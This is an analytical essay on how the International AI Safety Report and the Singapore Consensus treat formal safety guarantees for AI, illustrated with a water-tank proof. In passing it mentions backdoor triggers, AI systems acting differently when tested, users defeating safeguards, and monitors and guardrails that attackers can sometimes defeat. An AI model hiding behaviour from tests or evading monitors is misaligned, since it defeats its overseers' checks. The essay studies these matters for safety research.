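# Formal guarantees in the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus

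## What a formal guarantee is, and what the two documents are

A formal guarantee is a mathematical argument that a system will stay within stated limits. It may rule out failure altogether under explicit assumptions, or it may put an upper limit on the probability of failure. Engineers already use such arguments for drones, medical device software and robots that must avoid collisions. Some researchers want to extend them to general-purpose AI, which can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. Two international documents discuss this proposal, among many other topics. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) assesses the evidence on what AI can do, what risks it poses and which safeguards work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) covers the research that scientists consider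 most urgent. How much a formal guarantee is worth depends on its assumptions, as a simple example of a water tank shows.

### A proof and a test of the same tank

A pump fills a 100-litre tank. At each step, a controller reads a level sensor. If the reading is 97 litres or more, the pump stays off; otherwise it runs and adds at most 2 litres. The tank starts empty, and only the pump adds water. Can the tank overflow?

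A tester would run the pump and watch for spills. Ten thousand steps without a spill are good evidence about those steps and some evidence about similar ones. But the level can be anything up to 100 litres and the pump can deliver any amount up to 2 litres, so no set of tests can cover every combination.

A proof covers all of them at once. The claim to prove is that the level always stays below 99 litres. It holds at the start, because the tank is empty. Suppose it holds at some step. If the level is then 97 litres or more, the sensor detects this, the pump stays off and the level does not rise. If the level is below 97, the pump adds at most 2 litres, so the new level is below 99. Either way the claim still holds one step later, so it holds at every step. The tank therefore never reaches the 100 litres at which it would overflow. Computer scientists call a claim that every step keeps true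 an invariant, and finding a suitable one is often the hard part of verifying a program.

The tank can overflow if the sensor reads up to 4 litres low. When the tank holds 98 litres, the sensor may show 94, so the pump runs and fills the tank. If the sensor then shows 96, the pump runs again and 2 litres spill onto the floor. If the sensor always reads 4 litres low, a full tank always reads 96 and the pump never stops. The proof is still mathematically sound, but one line of it, "the sensor shows as much", was an assumption about the hardware. When that assumption is false, the proof no longer guarantees that the tank won't overflow.

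A simple test could have caught the fault. If the tank starts empty, the sensor always reads 4 litres low and the pump runs at full strength, the water spills at the fifty-first step. Tests can expose a false assumption that nobody thought to write down, which a proof on paper cannot do. An engineer who knows about the sensor error can also repair the proof by having the pump stop at a reading of 94 instead of 97. The pump then runs only when the true level is below 98, and it leaves the level below 100. Some of the tank's capacity goes unused when the sensor is accurate, and the new proof still assumes that the sensor is never off by more than 4 litres.

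### The vocabulary

The first edition of the Consensus, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), includes a glossary of systems engineering terms. The 2026 edition keeps the same definitions of the terms relevant here. A *specification* is a "specific definition of desired system behaviour". In the tank example, the specification is that the level never exceeds 100 litres. *Validation* means making sure that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. *Verification* means providing "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that the system meets its specification. The first edition pairs validation with the question "did I build the right system?" and verification with "did I build the system right?"

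The two questions can have different answers. An unplugged pump meets the tank's specification, and anyone could verify that. But during validation, its owner would find that the specification doesn't require the pump to supply water.

Verification in this broad sense would include ten thousand dry test steps, and might include an inspector's written opinion. *Formal verification* is verification by mathematical proof, which holds for every case that the stated assumptions cover. It has no glossary entry, but Song and colleagues describe it in their discussion of verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". Most of the difficulty lies in those assumptions, as the sensor example showed.

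A *quantitative bound*, which also has no glossary entry, is a justified upper limit on the probability that a system violates its specification. Suppose the tank's sensor has at most a one-in-a-million chance of misreading at each step, whatever happened at earlier steps. The original proof covers every run without a misreading. Over 10,000 steps, the probability of such a run is at least (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 0.99, so the probability of an overflow is at most about 1 per cent. This bound depends on the one-in-a-million figure being correct. The term *formal guarantee* covers both formal proofs and mathematically derived bounds.

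### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known plan for giving AI systems guarantees of this kind. The position paper, whose seventeen authors include the chair of the International AI Safety Report, groups several existing research programmes under one name and one three-part design.

Their starting point is that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a system that could do serious damage. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its failures, can miss some. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find, or a system could detect features peculiar to the test environment and behave differently there.

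Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests can yield numbers. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, they reason, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles under the same conditions. That is a little generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of covering the million miles without an intervention. The usual 95 per cent upper limit would be about three failures per million miles. Their own, more basic concern is that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them, so the test conditions would no longer hold.

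The proposed alternative treats the AI system as a *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to the system's possible next actions based on everything it has observed and done so far. The alternative also includes three other components.

| Component | Takes in | Produces | For the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A state of the world and an action | The possible next states and observations, with probabilities where these are known | From the level and the pump setting, the next level and sensor reading |
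| Safety specification | A policy and a world model | A score from 0 to 1 | The lowest probability, over everything the world model allows, that the level never exceeds 100 litres |
| Verifier | A policy and a world model, for a given specification | The score, or a range or estimate for it | The proof above, which gives a score of exactly 1 |

A world model is a function *m*: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), in a slightly tidied version of the notation in the paper's appendix. Here S is the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations; Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets of them. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy π and world model *m* a number ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates that number. A guaranteed safe AI system is the package ⟨π, *m*, ψ, V⟩, provided that the verifier's result falls in a range that someone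 has declared acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set the risk criteria by collective deliberation.

The world model returns a *set* of distributions because some uncertainty comes without probabilities. Economists and statisticians call this Knightian uncertainty. "Up to 4 litres low" is an example because it doesn't specify how often the sensor errs or how large the error typically is. The tank's controller scores 1 under a world model with an accurate sensor, but 0 under one with the 4-litre error, because that model allows a sensor that always reads 4 litres low and a pump that always delivers its full 2 litres.

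Without a world model, a verifier could check only how the controller's outputs depend on its inputs, for instance that it switches the pump off at a reading of 97. It could not check outcomes, such as whether the floor stays dry. The gap between outputs and outcomes is much wider for a chatbot, since whether its advice does harm depends on facts about the person who takes it. The specification is also harder to write. One definition of harm in the paper says roughly that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a starting point, and working out the default and the alternatives for an AI that talks to millions of people is much harder than writing "at most 100 litres".

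The definition allows the verifier to deliver a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs, a sound upper limit on the probability that it does not, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the verifier gets more computing time. The estimate is much weaker, because a user who stops the computation may not know how far off it is. On the paper's scale of verifiers from 0 to 10, ad hoc testing sits at level 1, while proofs and sound limits on the probability of failure sit at level 9. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where a finite run at least shows how much the verifier has left uncovered. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check it. Outsiders then need to trust the checker, but they don't need to understand how the AI system works inside.

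The resulting certificate guarantees that the system meets the specification, to a stated degree, only if the world behaves as the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution, as the repaired tank proof does by allowing for the full 4 litres. Because the model may still be wrong, they also give the general form of the sensor calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. They also suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the model has failed, as a float switch near the brim would do for the tank, and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over.

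An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply partly that every method of making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world, and that with a world model those beliefs are at least written down where a regulator can dispute them, which seems right. They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an ability to predict events, buried somewhere in a neural network, is not yet a model that people can audit or a verifier can use. They concede that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or intelligibility, and suggest listing a range of things people might do without attaching probabilities to them. In the tank example, however, a wide enough range reduces the guaranteed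 score to zero.

### The Report and the Consensus

The governments that met at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 commissioned the Report. An interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, came out in May 2024 with Yoshua Bengio (2024) as chair. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), followed in January 2025. After shorter updates, the second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, as the chair's office announced in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The Report's purpose is to bring together the scientific evidence for policymakers, and it makes no specific policy recommendations. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier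 of AI capabilities, so it drops topics such as bias, privacy and copyright that the 2025 edition covered. Countries and international bodies nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but does not control the text.

The Consensus came out of a conference that Singapore convened on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Werner (2025), in *Singapore Consensus Outlines Global Roadmap for AI Safety Research*, reported its release on 20 May. The organisers call it a living document, and they issued a revised edition in July 2026 after a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. It lists priorities for technical research, not policy research, and builds on the Report. Song and colleagues adopted the Report's definition of general-purpose AI, drew research proposals from it and from other published agendas, and modelled their arrangement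 on the 2025 edition, with one part each for assessing risks, developing safe systems and controlling them after release. The revision adds a fourth part on society's resilience to failures and misuse, and a companion report on AI agents, which are systems that act with little human oversight. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe the Consensus as an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report. Formal methods appear mainly in the part on development, but their inclusion doesn't show that they are ready for use, since researchers may list a method because it does not work yet.

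## What the International AI Safety Report says about guarantees

The statement in the International AI Safety Report that no method can guarantee the safety of general-purpose AI is about the tools that exist today, including ordinary testing and filtering. It leaves open whether researchers will find better ones, so it does not show that research on formal guarantees has failed, though policymakers may read it that way.

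The claim about existing methods appears often in the Report, and in prominent places. The claim about research is much harder to find. The interim report of May 2024 covers research on guarantees in roughly 300 words, spread over two chapters, and leaves it out of the executive summary. The first full edition, from January 2025, revises two passages that had mentioned provably safe AI. The new versions don't mention it and are more pessimistic in tone.

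### What no existing method can do

The interim report's executive summary states in a heading that "no currently known method provides strong assurances or guarantees against harm" from general-purpose AI. Under that heading, Bengio discussed training models to resist attacks, monitoring them after release, reducing bias and protecting privacy, but not mathematical proof. The heading therefore applies mainly to safeguards that developers already use. Policymakers who read only the summary would not learn that anyone was working on stronger safeguards.

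The claim varies in scope elsewhere in the interim report. Bengio wrote that tests of a model's behaviour are "spot checks" without quantitative guarantees, and that they often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. The section on risk management makes the broadest claim, that no single existing method can provide "full or partial guarantees of safety". This excludes quantitative bounds as well as proofs, because a bound would be a partial guarantee. The conclusion makes a narrower claim, which covers only quantitative guarantees for advanced models and systems.

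In the chapter on risks, Bengio wrote that computer scientists cannot give guarantees of the form "System X will not do Y" about general-purpose AI. The cited source is *GoEX* (2024), a paper by Patil, Zhang and colleagues about software for running AI applications that act on their own, which is a slightly odd choice for such a general statement. Taken literally, the statement is too strong. A developer can put a filter behind a chatbot that blocks any reply containing a particular ten-digit phone number, and a short proof would show that those ten digits never reach the user in a single reply. But the chatbot could still spell the number out in words. The statement is right about the harms that worry people most, because nobody can write those harms down as a list of forbidden strings.

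The claim about partial guarantees also needs qualification. As with the self-driving car, a test that finds no failures can support an upper limit on the failure rate. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from last month's traffic produce no harmful replies, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate of harmful replies on that traffic was below 0.1 per cent. This partial guarantee no longer applies once the users or their habits change, and it provides very little information about attacks, because attackers choose prompts that work rather than random ones. So the claim holds if "guarantee" means one that still applies when the inputs change, which is the kind needed for a safety decision.

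Weak proof techniques only partly explain why current models lack guarantees, because a proof can only establish something that is true. The International AI Safety Report found that users could get around models' safeguards with relative ease, and that developers could not rule out even one specific, overtly harmful behaviour across foreseeable situations. If some prompt makes a model explain how to build a bomb, then the statement "this model never explains how to build a bomb" is false, and no verifier could prove it. Someone would first have to build a safer model, or a safer system around it. The lack of guarantees for current models is therefore weaker evidence about formal methods than it seems.

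A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. Bengio wrote that researchers do not know how to specify abstract human preferences and values in a form usable for training general-purpose AI, and that it is unclear whether anyone could. His remark was about training, but it also applies to verification. In the interim report's examples, engineers can measure a spam filter's rate of false alarms with fairly high confidence, but they have no agreed definition of toxic language. Whether a sentence is toxic may depend on the prompt and the user's intent. A developer could pick a definition and prove something about it, but people who rejected the definition would have no reason to accept the result as a proof of safety.

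In the absence of guarantees, Bengio recommended defence in depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that one may work when another fails. Suppose three safeguards each miss one attack in ten. Together they miss only one in a thousand if they fail independently, but still one in ten if they all miss the same attacks. One in a thousand would therefore be a quantitative bound only if someone could justify the assumption of independence. The interim report includes evidence that chatbots were more likely to comply with harmful requests in languages that were rare in their training data. A filter trained on similar data could have the same blind spot, so that a translated request gets past both the model's training and the filter. Attackers will be looking for inputs that make the safeguards fail together.

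### What researchers hope to do

The claim about research appears most prominently in the list of key points at the start of the interim report's section on training. According to the last point, researchers are exploring how to obtain AI systems that are "safe by design or provably safe", although many open problems remain in scaling the methods to general-purpose AI. In the text of the two chapters, Bengio cited the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which had come out the same month, in five places.

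One idea taken from it is to check what a neural network produces instead of what goes on inside it, just as a mathematics teacher can find an error in a proof without knowing how the student came up with it. A neural network might generate explanations that people can understand and a program can verify. These could yield quantitative guarantees, though Bengio noted that nobody yet knew how to do this efficiently. This approach avoids having to understand the network's inner workings, which looked very hard in 2024. Researchers had worked out in detail how some very small networks do very simple tasks, but for large models their methods were unreliable or needed major simplifying assumptions. Bengio concluded that high-level interpretations could not support formal guarantees with the models and methods of the time.

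The interim report also favors mathematical guarantees because they may hold outside the conditions in which developers trained and tested the system. Trial and error, the usual way of developing neural networks, offers no such assurance. This advantage depends on the assumptions of the proof. The water tank had one faulty sensor, and a general-purpose AI system will encounter many more unexpected problems of that kind.

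The advantage is clearest for deliberate attacks. A 20-word prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can take about 10^94 forms, so developers cannot test or train a model on all of them. A mathematical proof of robustness could in theory cover every possible attack, much as the tank proof covers every level. Bengio mentioned this possibility but added that current models and methods do not allow it.

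Related research on *scalable oversight* concerns how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The International AI Safety Report says that researchers have proposed theoretical approaches that would, under certain assumptions, allow stronger assurances than existing methods, but it describes the published research as "highly preliminary". These assurances have the same form as formal guarantees, since they depend on stated assumptions, but they come from a different line of work.

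Bengio named an advantage and some obstacles but did not weigh them against each other or judge how promising the research is. A phrase like "many open problems remain" could describe a field close to success or one that will never succeed. The interim report is good evidence that some researchers think guarantees are worth pursuing, but not that experts in general find the approach promising or hopeless. All five citations go to one position paper, and three of that paper's authors also had roles in the interim report: Bengio as chair, and David Dalrymple and Stuart Russell as senior advisers. The passages may still be accurate, but they are not independent support for the paper.

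The International AI Safety Report uses similar terms for two different ideas. In the passages on provable safety, "safe by design" refers to systems built to achieve quantified levels of safety. In the section on risk management, "Safety by Design" is an established approach that puts user safety at the centre of product development. Bengio's example was limiting the length of users' interactions with a model, which a company can do immediately and without any proof.

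### Mathematical results on narrower questions

Of all the guarantees it discusses, the interim report is most favourable about privacy. It says that training a model on public data first and then adapting it may provide strong privacy guarantees for highly sensitive data, such as medical or financial records. Developers had rarely done this in real products. Privacy techniques can also make a model considerably less accurate, and they are hard to scale to large models.

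Privacy has one great advantage over safety in general, because researchers have managed to write a precise specification for it. The standard one is differential privacy, which Bengio and colleagues mentioned in 2025 as a way of controlling how much a model learns from its data. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's record, and let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

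P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing one person's record can make any given result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. An outsider who studies the finished model can therefore learn very little about whether that record was in the data. The guarantee covers any way of analysing the model, including ways that nobody has invented yet. To get a similar guarantee about what the model will say about bombs, researchers would need an equally precise definition of a harmful answer.

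Mathematics can also show that a goal is out of reach. The interim report cites results suggesting that an AI system may be unable to satisfy every definition of fairness at once under reasonable assumptions. It also judges that perfect defences against the removal of watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI-generated content, are probably impossible. Its chapters on risks and mitigation contain no comparable result for safety as a whole. There, the report states that guarantees are not possible with current models and methods, which is a much weaker claim than that they are impossible.

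The interim report treats mathematical arguments that AI is dangerous with similar caution. In some mathematical models of idealised agents, many agents that plan well enough would resist being switched off and gather resources, because this helps them reach their goals. Most of this research assumes that an agent's goal is chosen at random, whereas real developers have considerable influence over their systems' goals. The report therefore finds it hard to draw conclusions about real AI from these results. The same caution should also apply to proofs of safety, because the mathematics may be flawless while the assumptions don't fit the actual system.

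### Formal methods beside the other safeguards

The main paragraph on guarantees in the interim report's chapter on mitigation is about 120 words long. Adversarial training, which means attacking a model and then training it to handle the attacks, has its own subsection, roughly three times as long. Interpretability also has a subsection, and monitoring has a whole section. The chapter reviews evidence, so the difference partly reflects how much there was to report.

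The International AI Safety Report describes adversarial training as a principal and valuable method for making models more robust, but not sufficient by itself. The method generally needs an example of a failure before it can fix that failure, so developers have to keep responding as attackers find new ones. In image recognition, it often lowers performance on ordinary inputs. It can also make a language model less robust to attacks that the training did not include. Developers were still using it on the most capable models in 2024, but they were not using formal proofs of safety on those models.

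Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, was closer to formal methods in readiness. The interim report says it had some practical uses, such as finding flaws in a model and guiding edits to it, but its tools were not yet competitive with simpler techniques for many tasks. Some of the tools produced convincing but wrong explanations. Bengio also wrote that attempts to design interpretable models could not rule out harmful or unexpected actions, though they might help researchers understand how safe a model is.

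Monitoring and filtering had the strongest practical case. Developers can detect and block a significant proportion of malicious inputs before they reach the model, and can check outputs before the user sees them. Bengio judges that these measures can significantly reduce some risks, but attackers can sometimes defeat them. Human supervision adds another layer of protection when decisions are slow enough and the supervisor knows the subject, but it is impractical for a chat application with millions of users.

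Adversarial training and monitoring already reduce risk in real systems, but neither can show that the remaining risk is small. A formal guarantee would show that, if one existed for such a system. It was sensible for anyone choosing safeguards in 2024 to rely on the imperfect methods. Whether to fund research on guarantees is a separate decision that depends on more than the lack of results so far.

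### The January 2025 edition

The executive summary of the first full edition again puts the claim about existing methods in a heading. Bengio and colleagues write that in many cases even the best techniques have serious weaknesses and lack the numerical risk estimates and guarantees available in other safety-critical fields. This is a little more careful than the 2024 heading, because "in many cases" allows for exceptions and the comparison with other fields makes clear what kind of assurance is missing.

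Nuclear power is the main example of such a field in both editions. Some regulators require plant operators to estimate the probability of certain accidents and keep it below a set threshold, which the interim report gives as one in a million for a radioactive release beyond the plant. In 2024, Bengio wrote that it was not yet clear how anyone could obtain quantitative safety guarantees for general-purpose AI. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote only that the nuclear approach was not yet typical for general-purpose AI, because of many difficulties in quantifying its risks. A probability estimate is also weaker than a formal guarantee, since engineers can make one without proving that the true probability is no higher. The interim report still makes a modest case for estimating risks, on the grounds that even numbers too uncertain to rely on can clarify the assumptions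 behind a judgement of risk. Dalrymple and colleagues made much the same argument for world models.

The 2025 edition also has a table of 26 practices for managing risk, from red-teaming to whistleblower protection. The table does not include formal verification, but Bengio and colleagues offered it as an illustration, not a complete list. It includes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe and need not contain a proof. It also includes "safety by design", meaning putting users first. This edition's example is keeping harmful content out of the training data.

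Bengio and colleagues make their bluntest statement about guarantees in the key points of the section on technical challenges, where they write that it is "not yet possible to provide even approximate safety guarantees". The statement is part of a point about how little developers understand of their models' inner workings, which suggests that guarantees are missing because this understanding is missing. That is true of guarantees that depend on analysing the network, but less obviously true of the approach in which a program checks the network's outputs. Researchers had proposed that approach partly so that nobody would have to understand the network.

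In the 2024 version, Bengio wrote that some researchers believed they could develop provably safe systems by focusing on interpretable outputs, but that scientists had not yet done this for the most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues dropped both statements from the 2025 version. They explained instead that neural networks spread information across many neurons, so it was unclear whether interpreting their inner structures could give guaranteed assurances, and that modern systems "may be too complex to tractably make performance guarantees for".

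This last sentence applies to research as well as existing methods, since a system that is too complex for a guarantee may stay that way. But the argument for it is incomplete. The difficulty of interpreting a network is a reason to doubt guarantees that rest on interpretation, but it doesn't show that every kind of guarantee is intractable. We can check a mathematician's proof, for example, without understanding the mathematician's brain. A stronger argument would also have to show that the outputs are too hard to check. That may well be true of open-ended conversation, because the output alone doesn't show whether it will harm the user.

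The passage on harmful behaviour also changed. The 2024 version mentioned calls for measures to rule out all overtly harmful behaviour in all situations, citing Dalrymple and colleagues, and added that current practice did not meet even a lower standard. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues dropped that demand and instead reported that some researchers questioned whether current ways of developing AI could ever be made robust against obvious failures. The evidence included an experiment in which researchers undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on only ten harmful examples. A reader could take this as bad news for formal guarantees, since a system so easily changed is poorly suited to proof, or equally as a reason to build systems differently, which is what advocates of guarantees want to do.

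An argument added in 2025 gives some support to the case for formal guarantees. If AI agents can make long-term plans and tell a test from real use, testing may be a difficult or even impossible way to assure their safety. Bengio and colleagues attributed this argument to other researchers and did not go on to recommend proofs. The argument is about the limits of testing, and proofs would have to overcome many obstacles of their own before they could replace testing.

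The edition's key findings also list questions on which, according to Bengio and colleagues, researchers broadly agree that progress would be helpful. One is how to design general-purpose AI that behaves reliably. Better training and better monitoring would also answer this question, so its inclusion doesn't show agreement about formal guarantees.

| Edition | Place | On existing methods | On research into guarantees |
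|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, May 2024 | Executive summary | No known method gives strong assurances or guarantees | No statement |
| Bengio, May 2024 | Chapter on risks, technical risk factors | Nobody can guarantee that "System X will not do Y" | Some researchers believe provably safe AI may be possible |
| Bengio, May 2024 | Chapter on mitigation, key points and text | No single method gives full or partial guarantees | Work is under way, with many open problems |
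| Bengio, May 2024 | Conclusion | No technique gives quantitative guarantees | No statement |
| Bengio and colleagues, January 2025 | Executive summary | In many cases, no risk estimates or guarantees like those in other safety-critical fields | No statement |
| Bengio and colleagues, January 2025 | Section on technical challenges, key points and text | Not even approximate guarantees are possible yet | Modern systems may be too complex for guarantees |

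### The Key Updates of 2025

Two shorter updates followed before the next full edition. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), from November, reviews research on technical and non-technical ways of managing risk. The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), from October, covers advances in capabilities and what they mean for several risks. One advance matters for guarantees: new training techniques had allowed AI systems to reason step by step and to work on their own for longer. By the formula that Dalrymple and colleagues gave for an imperfect world model, a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step reduces the guarantee to about 99 per cent over 10,000 steps, and to about 37 per cent over a million. A system that acts for longer therefore needs a more accurate world model to have the same guarantee.

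## What the Singapore Consensus says about guarantees

Between May 2025 and July 2026, the text on formal guarantees in the Singapore Consensus shrank by nearly half, but its assessment of their present use stayed almost word for word the same. In the first edition, Song and colleagues discussed guarantees in about 350 words across two subsections. In the second, Bengio and colleagues used about 190 words in one subsection, although the main text had grown from 29 pages to 42. Both editions state that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. The documents give little support to the conclusion that scientists had lost faith in guarantees. They show that agents and recent incidents were receiving more attention, and they contain no evidence that research on guarantees had gone badly.

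### The May 2025 edition

Song and colleagues sorted technical research by the stages of an engineering project: specifying what a system should do, designing and building it, verifying that it meets the specification, and controlling it while it runs. Guarantees come up under both design and verification. In the tank example, lowering the reading at which the pump stops was a design decision, and proving that the new controller was safe was verification.

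Subsection 2.2.6, "Guaranteed safety by design", covered research programmes that aim to build systems that are certain to meet their specification, or that meet it with a known minimum probability. Song and colleagues cited the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues and named three lines of research: turning parts of what a model has learned into formally verified code, building world models with formal guarantees, and assembling systems from smaller verified components. They noted that only some of a model's knowledge can become verified code, and that world models "remain challenging to construct". They did not estimate how far any of the three was from use on a frontier model.

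The subsection ended by suggesting, more modestly, that guarantees could apply to only some modules of a system, so that people have less to control themselves. Suppose an AI agent can make payments only through a small program, and a proof shows that the program never pays out more than £100 a day, even if the agent is dishonest or incompetent. The company still has to watch whom the agent pays, but it no longer has to worry that the agent will empty the account overnight.

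Subsection 2.3.2 of the Singapore Consensus, "Quantitative and formal verification", said that quantitative, high-confidence assurance might offer a "strong potential foundation" for safe systems. It described formal verification as a special case that gives a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and compared bounds on risk to the safety standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors. It said proofs could cover code written by AI, the scaffolding around a model, and the measures that contain it, but judged that neither quantitative nor formal verification could yet provide strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems.

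The "100% guarantee" is consistent with that judgement. The figure means that a proof, once somebody has one, covers every case, while the judgement is about systems for which nobody has a proof. The figure also does not show that the proof's assumptions are true, and for the tank with the faulty sensor they were false.

A third passage on guarantees appears in the chapter on control. Song and colleagues described a guardrail called "Scientist AI", which would not act on its own but would estimate the probability that an agent's next action breaks a safety rule, and block the action if necessary. They wrote that certain approaches "could guarantee that unsafe actions will be identified, with quantitative error bounds". This is a bolder claim than anything in the subsection on verification, because it concerns what an AI agent does and not just the software around it. However, the error bounds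 weaken the promise that unsafe actions "will be identified". If the bound is above zero, the guardrail may miss some unsafe actions, and the guarantee only limits how many.

Song and colleagues also make a pessimistic remark about guarantees in the same chapter, citing Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety, a 1950s principle from the study of control systems. In their version, safety guarantees are possible only if a control system is generally at least as complex as the system it controls. That would be a serious problem, because much of the appeal of filters and proof checkers is that they are far simpler than the model. The tank example shows that the law can't be quite so strict, because the proof works even though the tank's level can take any value from 0 to 100 litres and its controller can only switch a pump on or off.

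Ashby's result is about keeping an outcome steady. Suppose D different disturbances can occur, the controller has R possible responses, and under any one response different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the controller cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With 100 disturbances and 2 responses, at least 50 outcomes remain. But a safety guarantee only requires that all the remaining outcomes be safe. The word "generally" allows for such cases, but a reader who took the remark at face value would be too pessimistic about simple safeguards.

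### The July 2026 edition, line by line

The table sets the main passages side by side.

| Passage | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subsection 2.2.6 | "Guaranteed safety by design" | "Building safer AI agents" |
| Subsection 2.3.2 | "Quantitative and formal verification" | "Quantitative verification of safety properties" |
| The three research lines | A list of about 150 words under design | One sentence of about 40 words under verification |
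| What formal verification gives | A "100% guarantee given specified assumptions" | No explanation |
| What the bounds limit | "Risk" | "The likelihood of certain behaviors" |
| What proofs could show about code, scaffolding and containment | That they "meet precise specifications" | That they "have specific safety-related properties" |
| Strong assurance about frontier behaviour | Not possible with current models and methods | The same words |
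| What more work may bring | "Sound and practically useful" ways to assure safety | "Practical" ways to assure safety-related properties |
| The guardrail | Could guarantee that unsafe actions will be identified, with error bounds | The same words |

The 2026 version cuts most of the detail from the three research lines. The 2025 version aimed to turn learned algorithms into "formally verified code", but the new one aims only to turn them into "code". The difference matters because a program extracted from a neural network may be easier to read than the network and still be full of bugs. The 2026 version also drops the formal guarantees for world models and, for verified components, the plan to build chains of verification upward from the hardware. It no longer includes the idea of guaranteeing only some modules, which is a pity because that was the easiest suggestion for companies to try.

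The three research lines also moved from design to verification, which makes them easier to misunderstand. Verification normally starts with a finished system and cannot succeed if that system is unsafe. These research lines are mostly ways to build a different system that someone could prove things about. A newcomer who finds them under the question "Does the system meet its specification?" may mistake them for tests that work on existing models.

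Bengio and colleagues cut the sentence about the "100% guarantee", a phrase that was easy to quote out of context. But the sentence was also the closest thing in the document to a definition of formal verification. The 2026 edition uses the term twice in its main text, in the introduction to the chapter on development and in 2.3.2, without explaining it. So readers no longer learn that a proof covers every case within its assumptions, while other quantitative evidence usually does not. A less dramatic sentence could have kept this distinction without the risk of misreading.

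Several smaller edits narrow what a guarantee would cover. The 2026 text replaces "risk", "specifications" and "safety" with "certain behaviors" and "safety-related properties". For example, an engineer might prove that a sandbox, a closed environment in which an agent can work without touching anything outside, never opens a network connection. That is a safety-related property, but the agent could still delete every file inside the sandbox, so the proof would not show that the whole system is safe. The new wording makes it harder to confuse the two. The change is slight in the sentence on code and scaffolding, because a precise specification can be narrow too. It is larger in the sentence on what future research may achieve, where Song and colleagues had hoped for assurances of safety and Bengio and colleagues hope for assurances of particular properties.

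The loss of the word "sound" may or may not be significant. In verification research, a sound method never certifies a system that breaks the rule. A method that is practical but not sound could give false guarantees, so dropping the word would lower the standard, though Song and colleagues may simply have meant "good" by "sound".

In contrast, the judgement about present use did not change. In both editions it begins "With current models and methods, it is not possible", and then says that more work may help. Fourteen months passed between the editions, and the same pages record new attacks, new kinds of agents and new uses of interpretability. The text doesn't show whether nothing important had happened in research on guarantees or nobody had revised the sentence.

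The 2026 edition keeps the promise about the guardrail, except that Bengio and colleagues introduce the "Scientist AI" with the words "it is possible that". Oddly, the word "guarantee" no longer appears in subsection 2.3.2, which covers proofs about ordinary software, although engineers have been proving things about software for decades. The word remains in the passage about a proposed AI system that would supervise other AI systems. The 2026 edition also drops the remark about Ashby's Law, so it lacks both the most pessimistic general claim about guarantees and the most emphatic optimistic one.

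The introduction to the chapter on development reflects almost none of these changes. It still lists program synthesis and world models "with formal guarantees" as design methods, although the part on design no longer discusses them. The sentence is probably a leftover, because it also lists model editing (making precise changes inside a trained model), and the subsection on that has disappeared too. The sentence on verification is slightly better evidence of continued support for formal methods. The 2026 revision of that sentence added that verification should also show that a system is what its developers claim, and kept formal verification as the example of a technique for high-confidence assurance. Readers who stop at the introduction will therefore think that formal methods are more usable than 2.3.2 suggests.

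### How the 2026 edition rates the methods of verification

The second edition adds a box at the start of each topic that lists recent developments, advantages and challenges. The part on verification has three of these boxes, so readers can compare formal methods with the neighbouring topics.

| Topic | Recent developments | Advantages | Challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (2.3.1) | People and attack algorithms consistently get harmful behaviour out of frontier systems | Effective at finding weaknesses, and a recognised pillar of risk assessment | Sometimes misses weaknesses, and is especially hard with several agents |
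| Quantitative verification (2.3.2) | Research is "ongoing" | If successful, could help give high-confidence assurances for some systems | "Not currently common or practical for frontier AI systems" |
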